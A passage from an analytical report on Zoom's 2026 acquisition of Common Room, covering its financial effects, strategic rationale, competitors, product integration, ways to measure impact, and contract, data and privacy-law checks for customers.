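| Net income a year earlier | $358.6 million | $612.9 million |
| Free cash flow | $472.4 million | $558.1 million |
| Enterprise revenue growth | 7.8% | 8.6% |

Net income more than quadrupled in the quarter to July because Zoom's shares in other companies became more valuable. Quartr's *Zoom (ZM) Q2 2027 earnings summary* (2026) attributes the whole $1.61 billion gain to Zoom's stake in Anthropic, while Constellation Research also mentions other items. The gain was unrealized, meaning Zoom still held the shares and had received no cash for them. Without investment gains in either year, profit before tax would have fallen from $403 million to $381 million.

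The effect reversed in the October quarter, when net income fell by almost half because Zoom's investment gains dropped to $10.2 million from $406.1 million a year earlier. Operating income, which excludes these gains, rose by about 2%. It would not make sense to attribute either the July profit or the October fall to Common Room.

The Anthropic stake also makes Zoom's share price a poor guide to the deal. Asianet Newsable's *ZM Stock Edges Higher Overnight* repeats an estimate that the stake is worth about $3.8 billion, or 15% of Zoom's market value. That may be a little high, or out of date, since Zoom's July balance sheet lists all of its strategic investments together at $3.8 billion. Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. On the July figures, a 7% fall in the value of these investments would cost Zoom as much as it paid for Common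 Room. Anthropic's shares can easily rise or fall by that much for reasons unrelated to sales software.

Common Room can account for little of the July quarter's growth in Enterprise revenue, the category its customers belong to, because Zoom owned the company for only about two weeks of the quarter. If Common Room had revenue of $20 million a year, it would have added about $0.8 million in that time, while Enterprise revenue grew by about $57 million. Chang also said that Enterprise growth had already risen by 0.6 percentage points from the quarter before. She attributed it to a wider range of products, including phones, call-centre software and paid AI features, and to fewer cancellations.

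The October quarter was the first full one with Common Room, and the acquisition could account for part of the further rise in growth from 7.8% to 8.6%. That rise was worth only about $6 million. If Common Room had $20 million of yearly revenue, it would add $5 million in a quarter, enough to explain most of the rise. With $10 million, it would explain less than half. In either case, at least nine-tenths of the 8.6% growth would have come from elsewhere.

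The revenue Zoom bought also doesn't show whether the purchase is working, since it would have appeared in Zoom's accounts even if Common Room had won no customers since July. The effect on year-over-year growth lasts a year. The quarter to October 2027 will be the first in which both that quarter and the one a year earlier include Common Room for all three months.

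## Whether Zoom's reasons for buying hold up

Zoom's reasons for buying Common Room start from its wider strategy, the "system of action". The name plays on "system of record", the trade's term for databases such as a CRM. Zoom thinks these databases are not keeping up with all the conversations people have, Computer Weekly reported. In May, Yuan gave the example of a sales rep who finishes a Zoom call and then updates the CRM by hand, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zoom’s most recent quarter highlights its transition to a system-of-action company* (2026). He wants Zoom's software to make that update too. In October Zoom (2026) added a "Unified Context Layer", which links a company's past conversations with its documents and other data so that AI agents can use them together.

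Zoom also hopes to charge for more than meetings. Chang said the strategy would give Zoom "a richer relationship with our customers", according to BCStrategies.

Common Room is a slightly odd fit for Zoom because its software starts working before any conversation takes place. Abhisht Arora, Zoom's chief strategy officer, described the deal as extending the system of action "upstream". This means that a visit to a pricing page, as well as a call, can now trigger the software.

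### Knowing whom to call

ZRA could not show a sales rep whom to call, or why to call this week rather than next. UC Today's *What Zoom's Common Room Acquisition Says About Its AI Strategy* (2026) treated this gap as the main reason for the deal.

But the gap was narrower than UC Today suggested. In September 2025, Zoom (2025) announced a prospecting agent for ZRA that would scan event lists and other sources of leads, pick out promising people, contact them by email or text message and book a first meeting. If Ruth Calder had signed up for one of the security firm's webinars, this agent might have found her, but nothing in Zoom's description suggests it would have noticed her reading the firm's guides.

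Zoom lacked a record of what potential buyers do and a way to identify them, and Common Room provided both. This is the best supported of Zoom's reasons for the acquisition, although the value of this data depends on how many of the signals are false alarms.

### Putting signals and conversations together

Zoom also expects software with both signals and call records to give better advice than software with only one. Lian, who now runs both Common Room and ZRA, made this argument when Zoom (2026) presented its plans for sales software on 15 September.

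Suppose Calder says on the call that she has no budget until March, then looks at the pricing page again in December. Software that records only the visit would prompt the rep to call her, while software that has only the call would do nothing. Software with both could wait until March, detect that two of Calder's colleagues have started reading the installation guide, and remind the rep what she objected to last time. The call could also help correct her profile. If she introduces herself as a security engineer, there is good reason to remove Ryan's job title from it.

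This reasoning is sound, but it applies mainly to people who have already spoken to the seller. If one in ten of the 610 flagged accounts in the earlier example had done so, call records would help with 61 accounts but not the other 549. So the combination should help more with stalled deals and existing customers than with choosing which strangers to call, the benefit Zoom stressed in July. Past deals can also improve the ranking of strangers by showing which signals tend to come before a sale, but the CRM already records which deals closed.

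Zoom has offered no test of the two products together. Its September announcement cited Barracuda Networks, a security company that reported closing 15% more deals with ZRA. That may be a good result for ZRA, but it doesn't show what Common Room's signals would add.

ZoomInfo, a sales-data vendor unrelated to Zoom, is a discouraging precedent. It bought Chorus, which records and analyses sales calls, in 2021, so it has owned both sales data and call data for five years. Owning both did not prevent its revenue from falling by about 2% in 2024, though weak demand from software companies, which are important customers, was probably a large part of the reason.

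### Fewer suppliers

Zoom said in its July announcement that sales teams are "drowning in tools but starved for clarity". These teams often buy contact data, buying signals and outreach software from different companies and have to make them work together. A single supplier would mean fewer contracts and less copying of data between systems.

Zoom has good evidence that customers buy its communications products together. In the *Q2 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, Chang said that about five of its ten largest phone deals in the July quarter included call-centre software, and that phone customers were also going on to buy ZRA. In the autumn quarter, the measure of spending by existing Enterprise customers rose from 99% to 100%. finanzen.at's *Zoom* (2026) attributes the rise to businesses moving their collaboration tools onto one platform.

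However, the IT department is mostly responsible for meetings and phones. A sales department that wants fewer suppliers would more naturally start with its CRM vendor, which it can't easily drop and which probably sells many of the same features. Customers also don't always want one supplier. In the August remarks published by Zoom, Yuan said customers sometimes replace several vendors with Zoom and sometimes keep them. One large US technology company added $1.9 million to its yearly Zoom contract while still using Google Workspace.

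CXM's *Zoom Acquires Common Room, Empowering Its Revenue Accelerator With Buyer Data* (2026) predicts "one fewer vendor invoice" for companies that already use ZRA. That would be true of a company that was paying for both ZRA and Common Room, or one that replaces a different signal vendor with Common Room. Any other ZRA customer that buys Common Room would be adding a product.

### A budget outside IT

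Yuan told analysts in August that Zoom now had an AI product "to target a sales department", which he called a big opportunity. Sales departments often have their own software budgets, and they may pay more for something that brings in deals than an IT manager would for another meeting feature. Common Room's customers also give Zoom a way to meet the people who control those budgets.

They still might not choose Zoom. Yuan admitted in May that customers don't readily think of Zoom as an AI company, and that even some Zoom employees didn't know what the new AI workflows could do, SiliconANGLE reported. A good relationship with the IT department is of limited help if the head of sales makes the decision and already likes Gong.

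A sales budget is also easier to lose, because a head of sales who buys software to win more deals can cancel it when the number of deals stays the same. Yuan said Zoom would like to offer outcome-based pricing for ZRA where it makes sense. Zoom and each customer would then have to agree on which sales the software had caused, and few companies know this for any of their sales tools.

### Buying instead of building

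UC Today pointed out that Common Room gave Zoom a working product, when it would otherwise have had only a plan to build one. Yuan said that Zoom develops ZRA itself and bought Common Room to speed up that work.

UC Today counts five notable acquisitions by Zoom since 2021, each extending work closely related to conversations Zoom already handled. The table shows the four before Common Room and the one deal that failed.

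| Company | Year | What it made | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kites | 2021 | Live translation | Joined Zoom's work on translation in meetings |
| Five9 | 2021 | Call-centre software | Five9's shareholders rejected the offer |
| Solvvy | 2022 | Customer-service chatbots | Became part of Zoom's customer-service software |
| Workvivo | 2023 | Internal communications | Zoom still sells it under its own name |
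| BrightHire | 2025 | Analysis of job interviews | Zoom still sells it under its own name |

Five9 would have been Zoom's largest acquisition by far. Zoom offered about $14.7 billion in its own shares in July 2021, but its share price then fell, which reduced the offer's value. Five9's shareholders voted against the deal that September. Zoom launched its own call-centre product, Zoom Contact Center, the following February.

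Solvvy's technology is more likely to have gone into Zoom Virtual Agent than into Zoom Contact Center. Virtual Agent is a chatbot and voice agent whose customer count more than tripled in the year to July 2026. UC Today describes Solvvy as the foundation of Contact Center, but Zoom did not announce the Solvvy purchase until May 2022, about three months after Contact Center launched.

Workvivo and BrightHire are the closest precedents for Common Room, since both were complete products with their own customers. When Zoom bought Workvivo, more than a million workers at hundreds of companies used it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zoom acquires employee engagement startup Workvivo* (2023). In the July 2026 quarter, a large US insurer that already used Zoom's meetings and phones signed one of Workvivo's biggest contracts, the kind of sale Zoom wants for Common Room. BrightHire has won Figma as a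 customer and expanded at HubSpot. Keybase fared less well. Zoom bought the encrypted messaging service in 2020, largely for its engineers, and the Keybase app got few new features afterward.

This history suggests that buying gets Zoom a product sooner, but not necessarily revenue. Tyler Radke, an analyst at Citi, recalled on the August call that Zoom's customer-service business had passed $100 million in ARR about five quarters earlier, which would be spring 2025, a little over three years after Zoom launched its own call-centre product. Workvivo took about as long to reach the same level after Zoom bought it, even though it already had hundreds of customers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since call centres are a larger market and Solvvy probably helped, but it doesn't show that buying was faster.

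Common Room had spent about six years on its software, which Zoom would have struggled to copy quickly. But neither company had built a link between Common Room's signals and Zoom's calls, so the purchase saved no time on that work.

### Why Common Room sold

Lian said she was selling because Zoom would connect Common Room's "graph", its linked records of people and companies, to the conversations in which sellers win deals, and because Zoom's money and worldwide sales force would let Common Room develop faster. Both reasons are plausible, and her new job running ZRA as well as Common Room puts her in a good position to connect the graph to those conversations.

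She did not mention the pressure on Common Room, which had apparently raised no money since 2021 and had about 180 people to pay. It may have been doing well enough not to need more money, but it was competing with much larger companies, and at least one similar startup had already given up. In July 2025, Koala was winding down its buying-signal product, and Lian was inviting Koala's customers to switch to Common Room.

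### The rivals

Zoom is entering a crowded market. Most of its rivals started with one part of the sales process and have since bought or built others.

| Company | Started with | Has added | Analyses calls | Holds the CRM record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | Call analysis | Email sequences, forecasting | Yes | No |
| Clari and Salesloft, merged in 2025 | Forecasting and email sequences | Call analysis | Yes | No |
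| Salesforce | CRM | Email sequences, AI prospecting agents | Yes | Yes |
| HubSpot | Marketing software | CRM, enrichment, AI prospecting agents | Yes | Yes |
| ZoomInfo | Contact data | Buying signals, call analysis | Yes | No |
| 6sense | Data on which companies are researching a product | Contact data, AI-written emails | No | No |
| Clay | Enrichment from many suppliers | AI research agents, buying signals | No | No |

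Gong is ZRA's most direct competitor. CXM puts its ARR in May at close to $500 million. According to Mitchell, Gong already draws on signals from marketing, customer-success teams and call centres. 6sense is closer to Common Room. In CXM's view, 6sense relies heavily on outside data about which companies are researching a product, while Common Room is better at catching smaller signs such as a product trial or a Slack thread. That difference matters most to sellers whose buyers leave such signs, mainly software companies.

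Zoom's main advantage is that it controls the meeting software used for many of the conversations Gong records, and it can show a rep a prompt while the customer is talking. It also has the phone system and the call centre, so it could in principle tell a rep that a customer due to renew next month has complained three times this week. Mitchell sees an opening for Zoom to connect sales with customer service like this, though Gong is moving in the same direction. The advantage is smaller at companies that hold their sales calls on Microsoft Teams.

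The most important thing Zoom lacks is the CRM record. Salesforce and HubSpot hold the official version of each deal. Managers often base commission on that record, so reps have to keep it up to date whichever other tools they use. A CRM's owner can also change the terms on which other companies access the data. In 2025 Salesforce, which owns Slack, restricted how outside software could copy and store Slack messages. Common Room reads both Slack and Salesforce, so it depends on a competitor for some of its most useful data. Zoom has a CRM called Bonsai, but it is designed for freelancers and small agencies and could not replace Salesforce at a company like Okta.

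Yuan's answer is that Zoom approaches the problem differently. Speaking about call centres in May, he called Zoom's approach "conversation centric rather than system-of-record centric". He has a point, since a recording shows what the customer said, whatever the rep typed into the CRM. But a recording doesn't settle which rep owns the account, and the final price may appear only in the contract. Zoom also helps its competitor whenever ZRA corrects a Salesforce record, because Salesforce's AI agents can then use the correction.

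### Whether a general AI agent could do the same job

A company could also skip the specialised software and connect a general AI agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to its own data. Both Zoom and Common Room have made this easier. In February 2026 Lian announced a connector that gives Claude access to Common Room's profiles through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI assistants to outside data and tools. In October Zoom (2026) opened its search to Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants. These assistants can search a company's Zoom meetings, chats and notes, and connected systems such as Salesforce. One version of the search is free for data held in Zoom.

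An agent with this access could read Marlow Stores' Salesforce record, find its job adverts, search past calls and draft an email to Calder. These tasks are most of what RoomieAI's research and writing agents do. The agent would be much less able to replace Common Room's collection of signals. Someone has to install the tracking code before Calder visits the website, store her page views, match them to her name and pay a supplier for her phone number. A company could have a coding agent build some of this, but the company would then have to maintain the system and buy the contact data itself. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was still using Common Room when Zoom agreed to buy it, which suggests that a good general agent doesn't make the data unnecessary.

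General agents threaten Common Room's writing and research features more than its data. They also weaken Zoom's argument for owning both call records and signals, because a customer could ask Claude to combine Zoom's call records with signals from Clay or 6sense instead of buying Common Room.

Ryan MacWilliams of Wells Fargo asked on the August call how the data customers gather in Zoom would help Zoom keep those customers. Yuan replied that Zoom would both open the data to outside AI through MCP and sell its own assistant, ZoomMate. This is probably the right choice, since few large companies would accept a supplier that blocked outside access to the records of their own meetings. But it means Zoom can't count on being the only company to use those conversations.

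### What analysts and the trade press think

Published opinion is mostly favourable but not very detailed. On the day of the announcement, Arjun Bhatia of the investment bank William Blair wrote that the deal "aligns with Zoom's M&A strategy" and its aim of building AI into everyday work, GeekWire reported. Zoom had not disclosed the price at the time, and Bhatia was judging the deal's fit with Zoom's plans, which does not show whether it will earn enough.

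Willsky (2026) wrote in *Zoom Has Upped the Ante in Supporting Sales Teams* that Common Room would complete Zoom's coverage of the sales cycle. Willsky puts Zoom and RingCentral, a business-phone company, ahead in sales support and expects their rivals to follow. That ranking makes sense among companies that sell phones and meetings, but a head of sales would compare Zoom with Gong and Salesforce. CXM was less enthusiastic, describing Zoom as buying its way into a category it did not already own.

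Outright criticism is hard to find. Only two analysts raised Common Room on the August call, and both asked how much it added to the revenue forecast. The deal may be too small to argue about, at about 1% of Zoom's market value. The strategy behind it has drawn more doubt. Zeus Kerravala, an industry analyst who writes for SiliconANGLE, said in May that the system of action had left many pundits "scratching their heads", though he thinks it is the right move.

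UC Today raised the most specific concern, noting that Zoom was absorbing BrightHire, Workvivo and Common Room at once and had published no timetable for integrating Common Room. Workvivo had been part of Zoom for three years by then, so the integration work is probably lighter than the list suggests. Yuan did not respond to UC Today directly, but he told analysts in August that the engineering, product and sales teams were coming together "very well", helped by Zoom's large AI team in Seattle. This was about six weeks after the deal closed, when customers had seen little of the two products working together.

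## How far the two products have been joined

Software companies use "integration" for anything from a shared price list to two products that react to each other's data. The table lists four levels of integration, using Ruth Calder and the security firm as the example.

| Level | What a customer gets | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| One contract | Both products from one supplier, on one order | The firm pays one bill for Common Room and ZRA |
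| One login | One account and one set of permissions for both | A rep who leaves the firm loses access to both at once |
| Shared data | One record of each person, visible in both | Calder's page visits appear beside the recording of her call |
| Action on shared data | An event in one product starts work in the other | Calder's remark about her budget postpones the next email |

A single contract and login save some administration, but Zoom's argument that signals and conversations are worth more together depends on shared data and on software that acts on that data.

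Both products connect to Salesforce, so the CRM already joins them loosely. If a rep saves Calder there as a contact, ZRA can match her calls to that record and Common Room can match her page visits. A customer could do much the same with Gong in place of ZRA. To improve on two separate products that share a CRM, a link owned by Zoom has to carry more information than Salesforce already does.

### August: teams and a contract

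On 25 August, Yuan spoke optimistically about teams coming together in Seattle but named no feature that used both products. In the *Q2 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, he also lists engagement and forecasting features as "upcoming", separately from Common Room.

The only customer example Zoom gave that day was Okta, which had expanded its Common Room contract. Zoom said Okta wanted to combine customer information from several platforms and spot likely buyers sooner, both of which Common Room already offered before the deal. Zoom did not mention ZRA when discussing Okta, so the expansion doesn't show the two products joined even by a single contract.

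The expansion may also predate the deal, since Zoom dated it only to the quarter from May to July. If the large customer signed after 2 July, it was at least willing to spend more knowing that Zoom was about to take over Common Room.

### September: one contract

On 15 September Zoom (2026) began selling Common Room through its own sales channels as "Common Room by Zoom". This is the clearest integration so far, and it lets customers buy both products under one contract. Zoom may well also offer a shared login, which is routine work for a software company, but it did not mention one in the announcement.

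Lian's appointment as general manager of both products lets one person decide which product gets a new feature and which overlapping feature to drop, but it does not combine the software itself.

Zoom launched two additions to ZRA on the same day. Engage runs sales sequences, which the security firm runs in Outreach. It shows each rep whom to contact next, and "automated triggers" start some of the work. It also shows managers which sequences get results. Zoom's Auto Dialer, which places the calls, costs extra.

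Forecast combines open deals into a sales forecast that changes as the deals do. If the security firm expects $4 million of new business this quarter, a manager can open that figure, follow it down through teams and reps to a $60,000 deal with Marlow Stores, and check the deal against the call history. If Calder said on the call that she had no budget until March, the manager can take the $60,000 out of this quarter. This check needs only call records and the CRM. Forecast can also write such changes back to the CRM. ZRA already offered forecasts in July, so Forecast extends an existing feature.

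Zoom probably began work on both before it bought Common Room. They came out about two months after the closing, and Yuan had said in August that Zoom develops ZRA itself.

Zoom also still sells each product on its own. ZRA now comes in three tiers: Essentials, Premium and Elite. Elite consists of Premium plus Engage and Forecast, and customers can add Common Room as a separate purchase. A company can therefore buy the most complete version of ZRA without getting any of Common Room's data.

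Zoom claimed more than joint selling. It presented the products together as a "revenue OS" that takes a sales team from a buyer's first anonymous visit through to a larger contract after the sale. But it called this a vision, and said that signals, conversations and results would come to improve one another "over time". Its descriptions of individual features are less ambitious. For example, Zoom did not say whether signals from Common Room can be used as triggers in Engage.

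Zoom now also has three tools that help write or schedule messages to prospects: Engage, RoomieAI Activate and the prospecting agent it announced for ZRA in 2025. They could be used together, with RoomieAI writing the email and Engage setting the time to send it. Zoom did not explain in September which tool handles which task, and a customer who buys both products may have to decide.

### October and November: the context layer

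The Unified Context Layer, which Zoom (2026) introduced at its Zoomtopia conference on 20 October, is much closer to shared data. It covers past conversations and documents, as well as recent activity in Zoom and other connected applications. If it included Common Room's profiles, an agent preparing a rep for a call could see what Calder had read as well as what she had said.

Zoom does not mention Common Room or ZRA in its description of the layer. The six features it lists alongside the layer cover meeting transcripts, notes, chat and teams of ZoomMate agents. My Notes Workflows is the closest to sales work. It turns a meeting summary into follow-up tasks in tools such as Salesforce and includes ready-made versions for sales teams. Zoom expected to release it in October.

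Zoom also announced Customer Profiles, due in November, for its customer-service software. These collect a customer's recent dealings with a company across different channels. Building them requires much the same identity resolution as Common Room's Person360, so they would be a natural first use for the acquired technology outside sales. Zoom did not say whether the profiles use that technology.

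Asianet Newsable reported that Yuan brought up the context layer again on the results call of 23 November. The article does not mention Common Room, but it is short, written for shareholders, and mostly about Zoom's Anthropic stake.

The table shows where each launch since the closing falls on the four-level scale. None of the launches requires a customer to have both Common Room and ZRA.

| Launch | Status | Products needed | Level shown for Common Room and ZRA |
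|---|---|---|---|
| Sales Assist, Ask ZRA and Sales Roleplay, 22 July | Generally available | ZRA | None |
| Common Room by Zoom, 15 September | On sale | Common Room | One contract |
| Engage and Forecast, 15 September | Rolling out from that date | ZRA | None confirmed |
| ZRA Elite, 15 September | On offer | ZRA | None, since Common Room is extra |
| Unified Context Layer, 20 October | Search by outside AI assistants available, other features due by early 2027 | Other Zoom products | None confirmed |
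| Customer Profiles, 20 October | Expected in November | Zoom's customer-service software | None confirmed |

The easiest way to use the two sets of data together now may be to have an outside assistant such as Claude read Calder's Common Room profile and search the firm's Zoom meetings. This would work equally well without the acquisition.

### One deal, step by step

Suppose the security firm buys Common Room and ZRA Elite and uses them to sell to Marlow Stores. The table lists the steps in that sale and shows which ones the two companies have described as automatic.

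| Step | Products involved | Is it automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Calder fills in a form, and her earlier page visits join her profile | Common Room | Yes |
| Her score puts her in a segment, and the rep gets an alert | Common Room | Yes, once an administrator has set it up |
| She enters a sequence of emails and calls | Common Room to Engage | Not confirmed |
| The rep gets a task to call her | Engage | Yes |
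| The software analyses the call | ZRA | Yes, if the firm records its calls |
| Her remark about the budget reaches her profile | ZRA to Common Room | Not confirmed |
| The manager sees the deal beside its call history | ZRA to Forecast | Yes |
| The new closing date reaches Salesforce | Forecast to the CRM | Forecast can send it, but perhaps only when someone tells it to |
| After the sale, rising usage prompts a call about a larger contract | Common Room to Engage | Not confirmed |

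Every step that stays within one company's original products works without much help, but the three steps that require information to pass between Common Room and ZRA are unconfirmed.

Adding Calder to Engage should be the easiest of these to automate, because Common Room's workflows already add people to sequences in other vendors' tools. Until Zoom builds that connection, the rep can read the alert in Slack and add her by hand. If each addition takes two minutes, adding the 610 flagged accounts from the earlier example would take about 20 hours. A firm that already uses Outreach with Common Room can avoid this work by keeping Outreach.

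Sending information back from the call is harder and matters more. The software has to recognise that "nothing until March" is about the budget, work out which person in the meeting said it, find her profile and determine what to change in it. If it does none of this, Calder's December visit to the pricing page will raise her score and may trigger an automatic email, a mistake that owning both products should prevent.

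The CRM offers a partial workaround. If the rep moves the closing date to March in Salesforce, the firm may be able to hold back emails until then. The rep would have to type in the date, which is the chore Yuan wants Zoom's software to take over. My Notes Workflows might do it instead, by turning the meeting summary into a Salesforce update. But the closing date is only a small part of what Calder said, and Common Room could not use it to identify her as a security engineer rather than a warehouse manager.

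### The growth and sales figures

Zoom's slides for its August results, *Q2 FY27 Earnings* (2026), present the 41% growth in ZRA customers together with the acquisition of Common Room, so readers could easily take the growth as a result of the purchase.

The growth figure compares the end of July 2026 with a year earlier. Zoom owned Common Room for about 15 of those 365 days, and did not offer it through its own sales channels until six weeks after the period ended. ZRA had been growing faster before the deal. In slides for the quarter to January 2026, Zoom (2026) reported that the number of ZRA customers had grown 50% in a year. Percentage growth normally slows as a product gets bigger, and Common Room had too little time to affect it.

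A customer count is also a poor measure of how much each company uses the product, because a business with five ZRA users counts the same as one with 500. Nor does it show whether any of them use Common Room. Results for the quarter to October would include only 47 days of joint selling, and a sale can take months. The first full quarter of joint selling ends on 31 January 2027.

Barracuda's figures come from its use of ZRA. Besides the 15% rise in closed deals, the company reported that deals moved 5% faster and that reps reached 100% to 140% of their sales targets. Zoom did not give the dates or say what Barracuda compared these results with.

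A company can close 15% more deals without getting any better at selling. Suppose it closes 200 of 1,000 possible deals in one half-year and 230 of 1,150 in the next. Its reps won one in five both times, and the 15% increase came from having more prospects, perhaps because of a new product or a larger marketing budget. ZRA mainly helps reps handle conversations and managers coach them, so the share of deals won would be a better measure of its effect.

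The other two figures are also hard to interpret. If deals move 5% faster, one that used to take 100 days takes about 95, a difference that could be chance if the company closes few deals. Companies set their own sales targets, and Zoom did not say how many reps the range covers or how they did before ZRA. If Barracuda's best reps were also the keenest users of the software, they would have beaten their targets anyway.

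Zoom also pointed to a 2026 comparison of revenue software in which IDC, a market research firm, named it a Leader. That ranking supports the view that ZRA is competitive, but it does not measure whether customers sell more when they use ZRA with Common Room.

### How to measure the effect

Zoom already tells investors how many of its largest phone deals include call-centre software, and it could easily report how many Common Room deals include ZRA. That figure would show whether the sales force can sell the two products together, but it could rise quickly even if the products never exchanged any data.

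Customers could already buy both products from two suppliers before July 2026. The merger can add only the link between them, so the right comparison is between using the products separately and using them joined. Comparing customers who have both products with customers who have one would not show whether the link helps, because companies that buy both probably have larger sales teams and more money for marketing, and would close more deals even without the software.

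A customer that has both products could test the link between them by turning it on for a randomly chosen half of its accounts. Reps would have the same tools for the other half, but the tools would not exchange data. The customer would then compare the two halves on the share of accounts that bought something and the number of complaints and requests to stop emailing.

Such a test needs many accounts. If 4% of accounts would buy without the link and 5% with it, the customer would need about 6,700 accounts in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Meetings are more common than sales, so detecting a rise from 10% to 12.5% in the share of accounts that agree to one would take only about 2,500 in each half. However, more meetings don't always bring more sales. Few customers have enough accounts to measure the effect on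 sales on their own, but Zoom could combine results from several customers.

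## What customers should check

A company that uses or is considering Common Room should check the contract first, because a bad clause is hard to remove after signing. It should then find out where the data goes and what its legal duties are, and run a trial if all of that is acceptable.

### The contract

The sale doesn't by itself change a customer's agreement with Common Room. If Common Room survives as a Zoom subsidiary, the agreement normally stays with Common Room until the customer signs something new, probably a Zoom order form at renewal. Customers can check which company that form names, because the terms may differ. According to Zoom (2023), its standard terms are an agreement with Zoom Communications, Inc. and its affiliates, but a master subscription agreement takes precedence if the customer has signed one.

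In early September, Zoom listed Workvivo and BrightHire among its affiliates, but not Common Room. The omission may only be a delay, since Zoom added Workvivo about six months after announcing that purchase. Zoom's services description, which sets out special terms for each product, covered ZRA in July but did not mention Common Room. Customers should therefore ask which document governs Common Room and have it attached to the order.

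Anyone buying both products should read the ZRA terms carefully. ZRA requires a paid subscription to Zoom Meetings or Zoom Phone, and access ends if that subscription ends. Fees are non-cancelable and non-refundable "except as explicitly provided otherwise". These terms also take priority over conflicting terms in any other contract between Zoom and the customer. A firm that negotiates a right to cancel should make sure the clause names ZRA and overrides these terms, or it may have no effect.

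The main questions when renewing Common Room are whether the contract renews automatically, how much notice the customer must give to leave, and how far the price can rise. The quote should also state the usage limits. Common Room advertises enrichment with "no per-enrichment cost", but the number of company lookups from IP addresses varies by plan, according to its *FAQs*. Common Room also says that naming individual US visitors through Vector costs extra after the first 1,000 credits a month. A customer that relies on the 99.9% uptime promised in Common Room's *Your business is built on trust. Ours is, too*, which allows about nine hours of downtime a year, should check that the promise still applies under Zoom's terms.

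Customers should test the data export before they need it. Common Room's *Exporting Data with S3* (December 2024) describes weekly exports of contacts and companies and daily exports of new activity, both set up with help from Common Room's staff. The activity files omit the content of messages. If the security firm left Common Room, its files would show that Ruth Calder had posted in its forum on a given day, but it would have to return to the forum to read her post.

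The export also has no permanent ID for each person, because Common Room keeps merging and separating profiles. Instead, the export includes tokens that link activities to contacts. A firm can test these links by exporting 100 familiar profiles and rebuilding their histories in a spreadsheet. It should also request a one-time export of all past activity and ask whether it may keep using purchased phone numbers and job titles after the contract ends.

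None of this guarantees that Common Room or ZRA will keep working with Microsoft Teams, Google Meet or Gong. In its summer job advert for a manager of Common Room's integrations, Zoom wanted experience with Salesforce, HubSpot, Outreach and Salesloft, so it evidently still cared about links to competitors. The job also included "migrations, deprecations" (deprecation means retiring a feature), but that is ordinary work for a product manager and not evidence of a plan to drop anyone. Under Zoom's services description, apps that other companies publish in its marketplace can disappear at any time, and Zoom does not support them.

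A customer that depends on one of these links should name it in the order form, with a notice period and a right to leave without penalty if the link stops working. The clause should also specify which data the link must copy, because a link that still exists but copies only the date of a Gong call, and not its transcript, is much less useful.

### Where the data goes

Common Room's product page does not name the dozens of outside providers that supply details for its profiles. Customers should ask for the names, and for the source of each field in a sample of real profiles. Without this information, a customer will struggle to answer a person who asks where it got their mobile number.

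Subprocessors are subcontractors that handle a customer's data on a vendor's behalf, and are different from data suppliers. Zoom's subprocessor list includes Amazon, Google and Oracle for cloud computing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity may process "Customer Content and context" when a customer turns on AI features. The list had last changed on 29 April, before the deal, and did not include Vector, so it may not cover Common Room. A customer needs Common Room's own list, with the countries where each subprocessor works and a promise of notice before any change.

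It should also ask whether profiles can flow into Zoom's other products, especially the Unified Context Layer, and whether an administrator can prevent it. If the security firm's customer-service staff also use Zoom, a support agent who opens Calder's record might see her GitHub activity or sales score without having a good reason to. Zoom's general privacy promises may not settle this, because Zoom's *Privacy Statement* excludes products that have a separate privacy policy, and Common Room had its own before the sale.

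### AI training and the 2023 dispute

Zoom's current position on AI training dates from a public dispute in August 2023, when users noticed that terms Zoom had changed that March appeared to let it use customer content for machine learning. On 7 August Zoom added a promise not to train AI on audio, video or chat without the customer's consent. Critics pointed out that a meeting's host could give that consent while other participants had little choice but to leave.

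Four days later, Zoom dropped the exception for consent and promised not to use audio, video, chat, screen sharing, attachments or similar content to train its own AI models or anyone else's. Zoom has kept this policy since, which still allows Anthropic or OpenAI to process a call to produce a summary.

The effective date on Zoom's terms doesn't reliably show whether the wording has changed. The version Zoom filed with a British government purchasing site in January 2026 has an effective date of 11 August 2023, but it uses the name Zoom Communications, which the company adopted only in late 2024, so Zoom must have edited the text without changing the date. Customers should save a copy of the terms they accept and check that the training promise is still there.

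The promise also fits Common Room badly because it was written for calls and messages, while Common Room holds CRM records, page visits and scores. Before the sale, Common Room's *The intelligence platform built for enterprise GTM* advertised "Zero data retention for AI". This usually means the company running the language model deletes each request after answering it. It does not rule out Common Room using customers' data to improve its own matching or scoring models.

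The same page describes software that "strengthens with use", which could mean that it learns from one customer's data or from everyone's. If the security firm corrects a false merge between Ruth and Ryan Calder, the correction might improve matching only in its own account, or also for a competitor that uses Common Room. The contract should specify which applies and whether the firm can refuse to let its data improve matching for others. Those terms should cover scores and other derived data as well as the original records.

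### The law on profiling

EU law separates the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Zoom calls its customers controllers and itself a processor. Common Room's *Community Verification Bot and Roomie Bot Privacy Policy* (2021) similarly refers people with questions about customer data to the customer. This description fits data that the security firm supplies better than it fits purchased contact details, because a company that builds a database to sell to many customers is usually a controller too.

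| Duty | The customer's part | The supplier's part |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie consent | Get consent before the script runs | Make the script work with a consent banner |
| Telling people about their profiles | Inform those it adds to its database | Inform those in its own database |
| Objections and deletion | Stop the marketing and pass on the request | Delete the customer's copy when told to |
| California's data-broker rules | Usually none, unless it sells personal data | Register and process deletion requests, if it is a broker |
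| Recording calls | Get any consent the law requires | Provide a notice or announcement |

Suppose Calder works in Marlow Stores' Dublin office. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply even if the security firm has no office in Europe, because the firm is monitoring the behaviour of someone there. Separate EU rules require her consent before the tracking script sets its cookie. Common Room doesn't supply a consent banner, so the firm has to connect the script to its own banner.

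In an FAQ answer about GDPR, Common Room says its tracking does not collect "any PII" by default and only identifies a visitor's employer. PII, or personally identifiable information, is an American term. The GDPR's "personal data" is broader and can include an IP address or a cookie that distinguishes one browser from others. The cookie later ties Calder's visits to her name, so treating those visits as anonymous would be risky.

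The script also captures every form with an email field on the pages where it runs, according to Common Room. A job application or a request to delete personal data could therefore identify someone to the sales team. Customers can choose which pages to track, and should exclude pages with forms like these.

#### People who never gave their details

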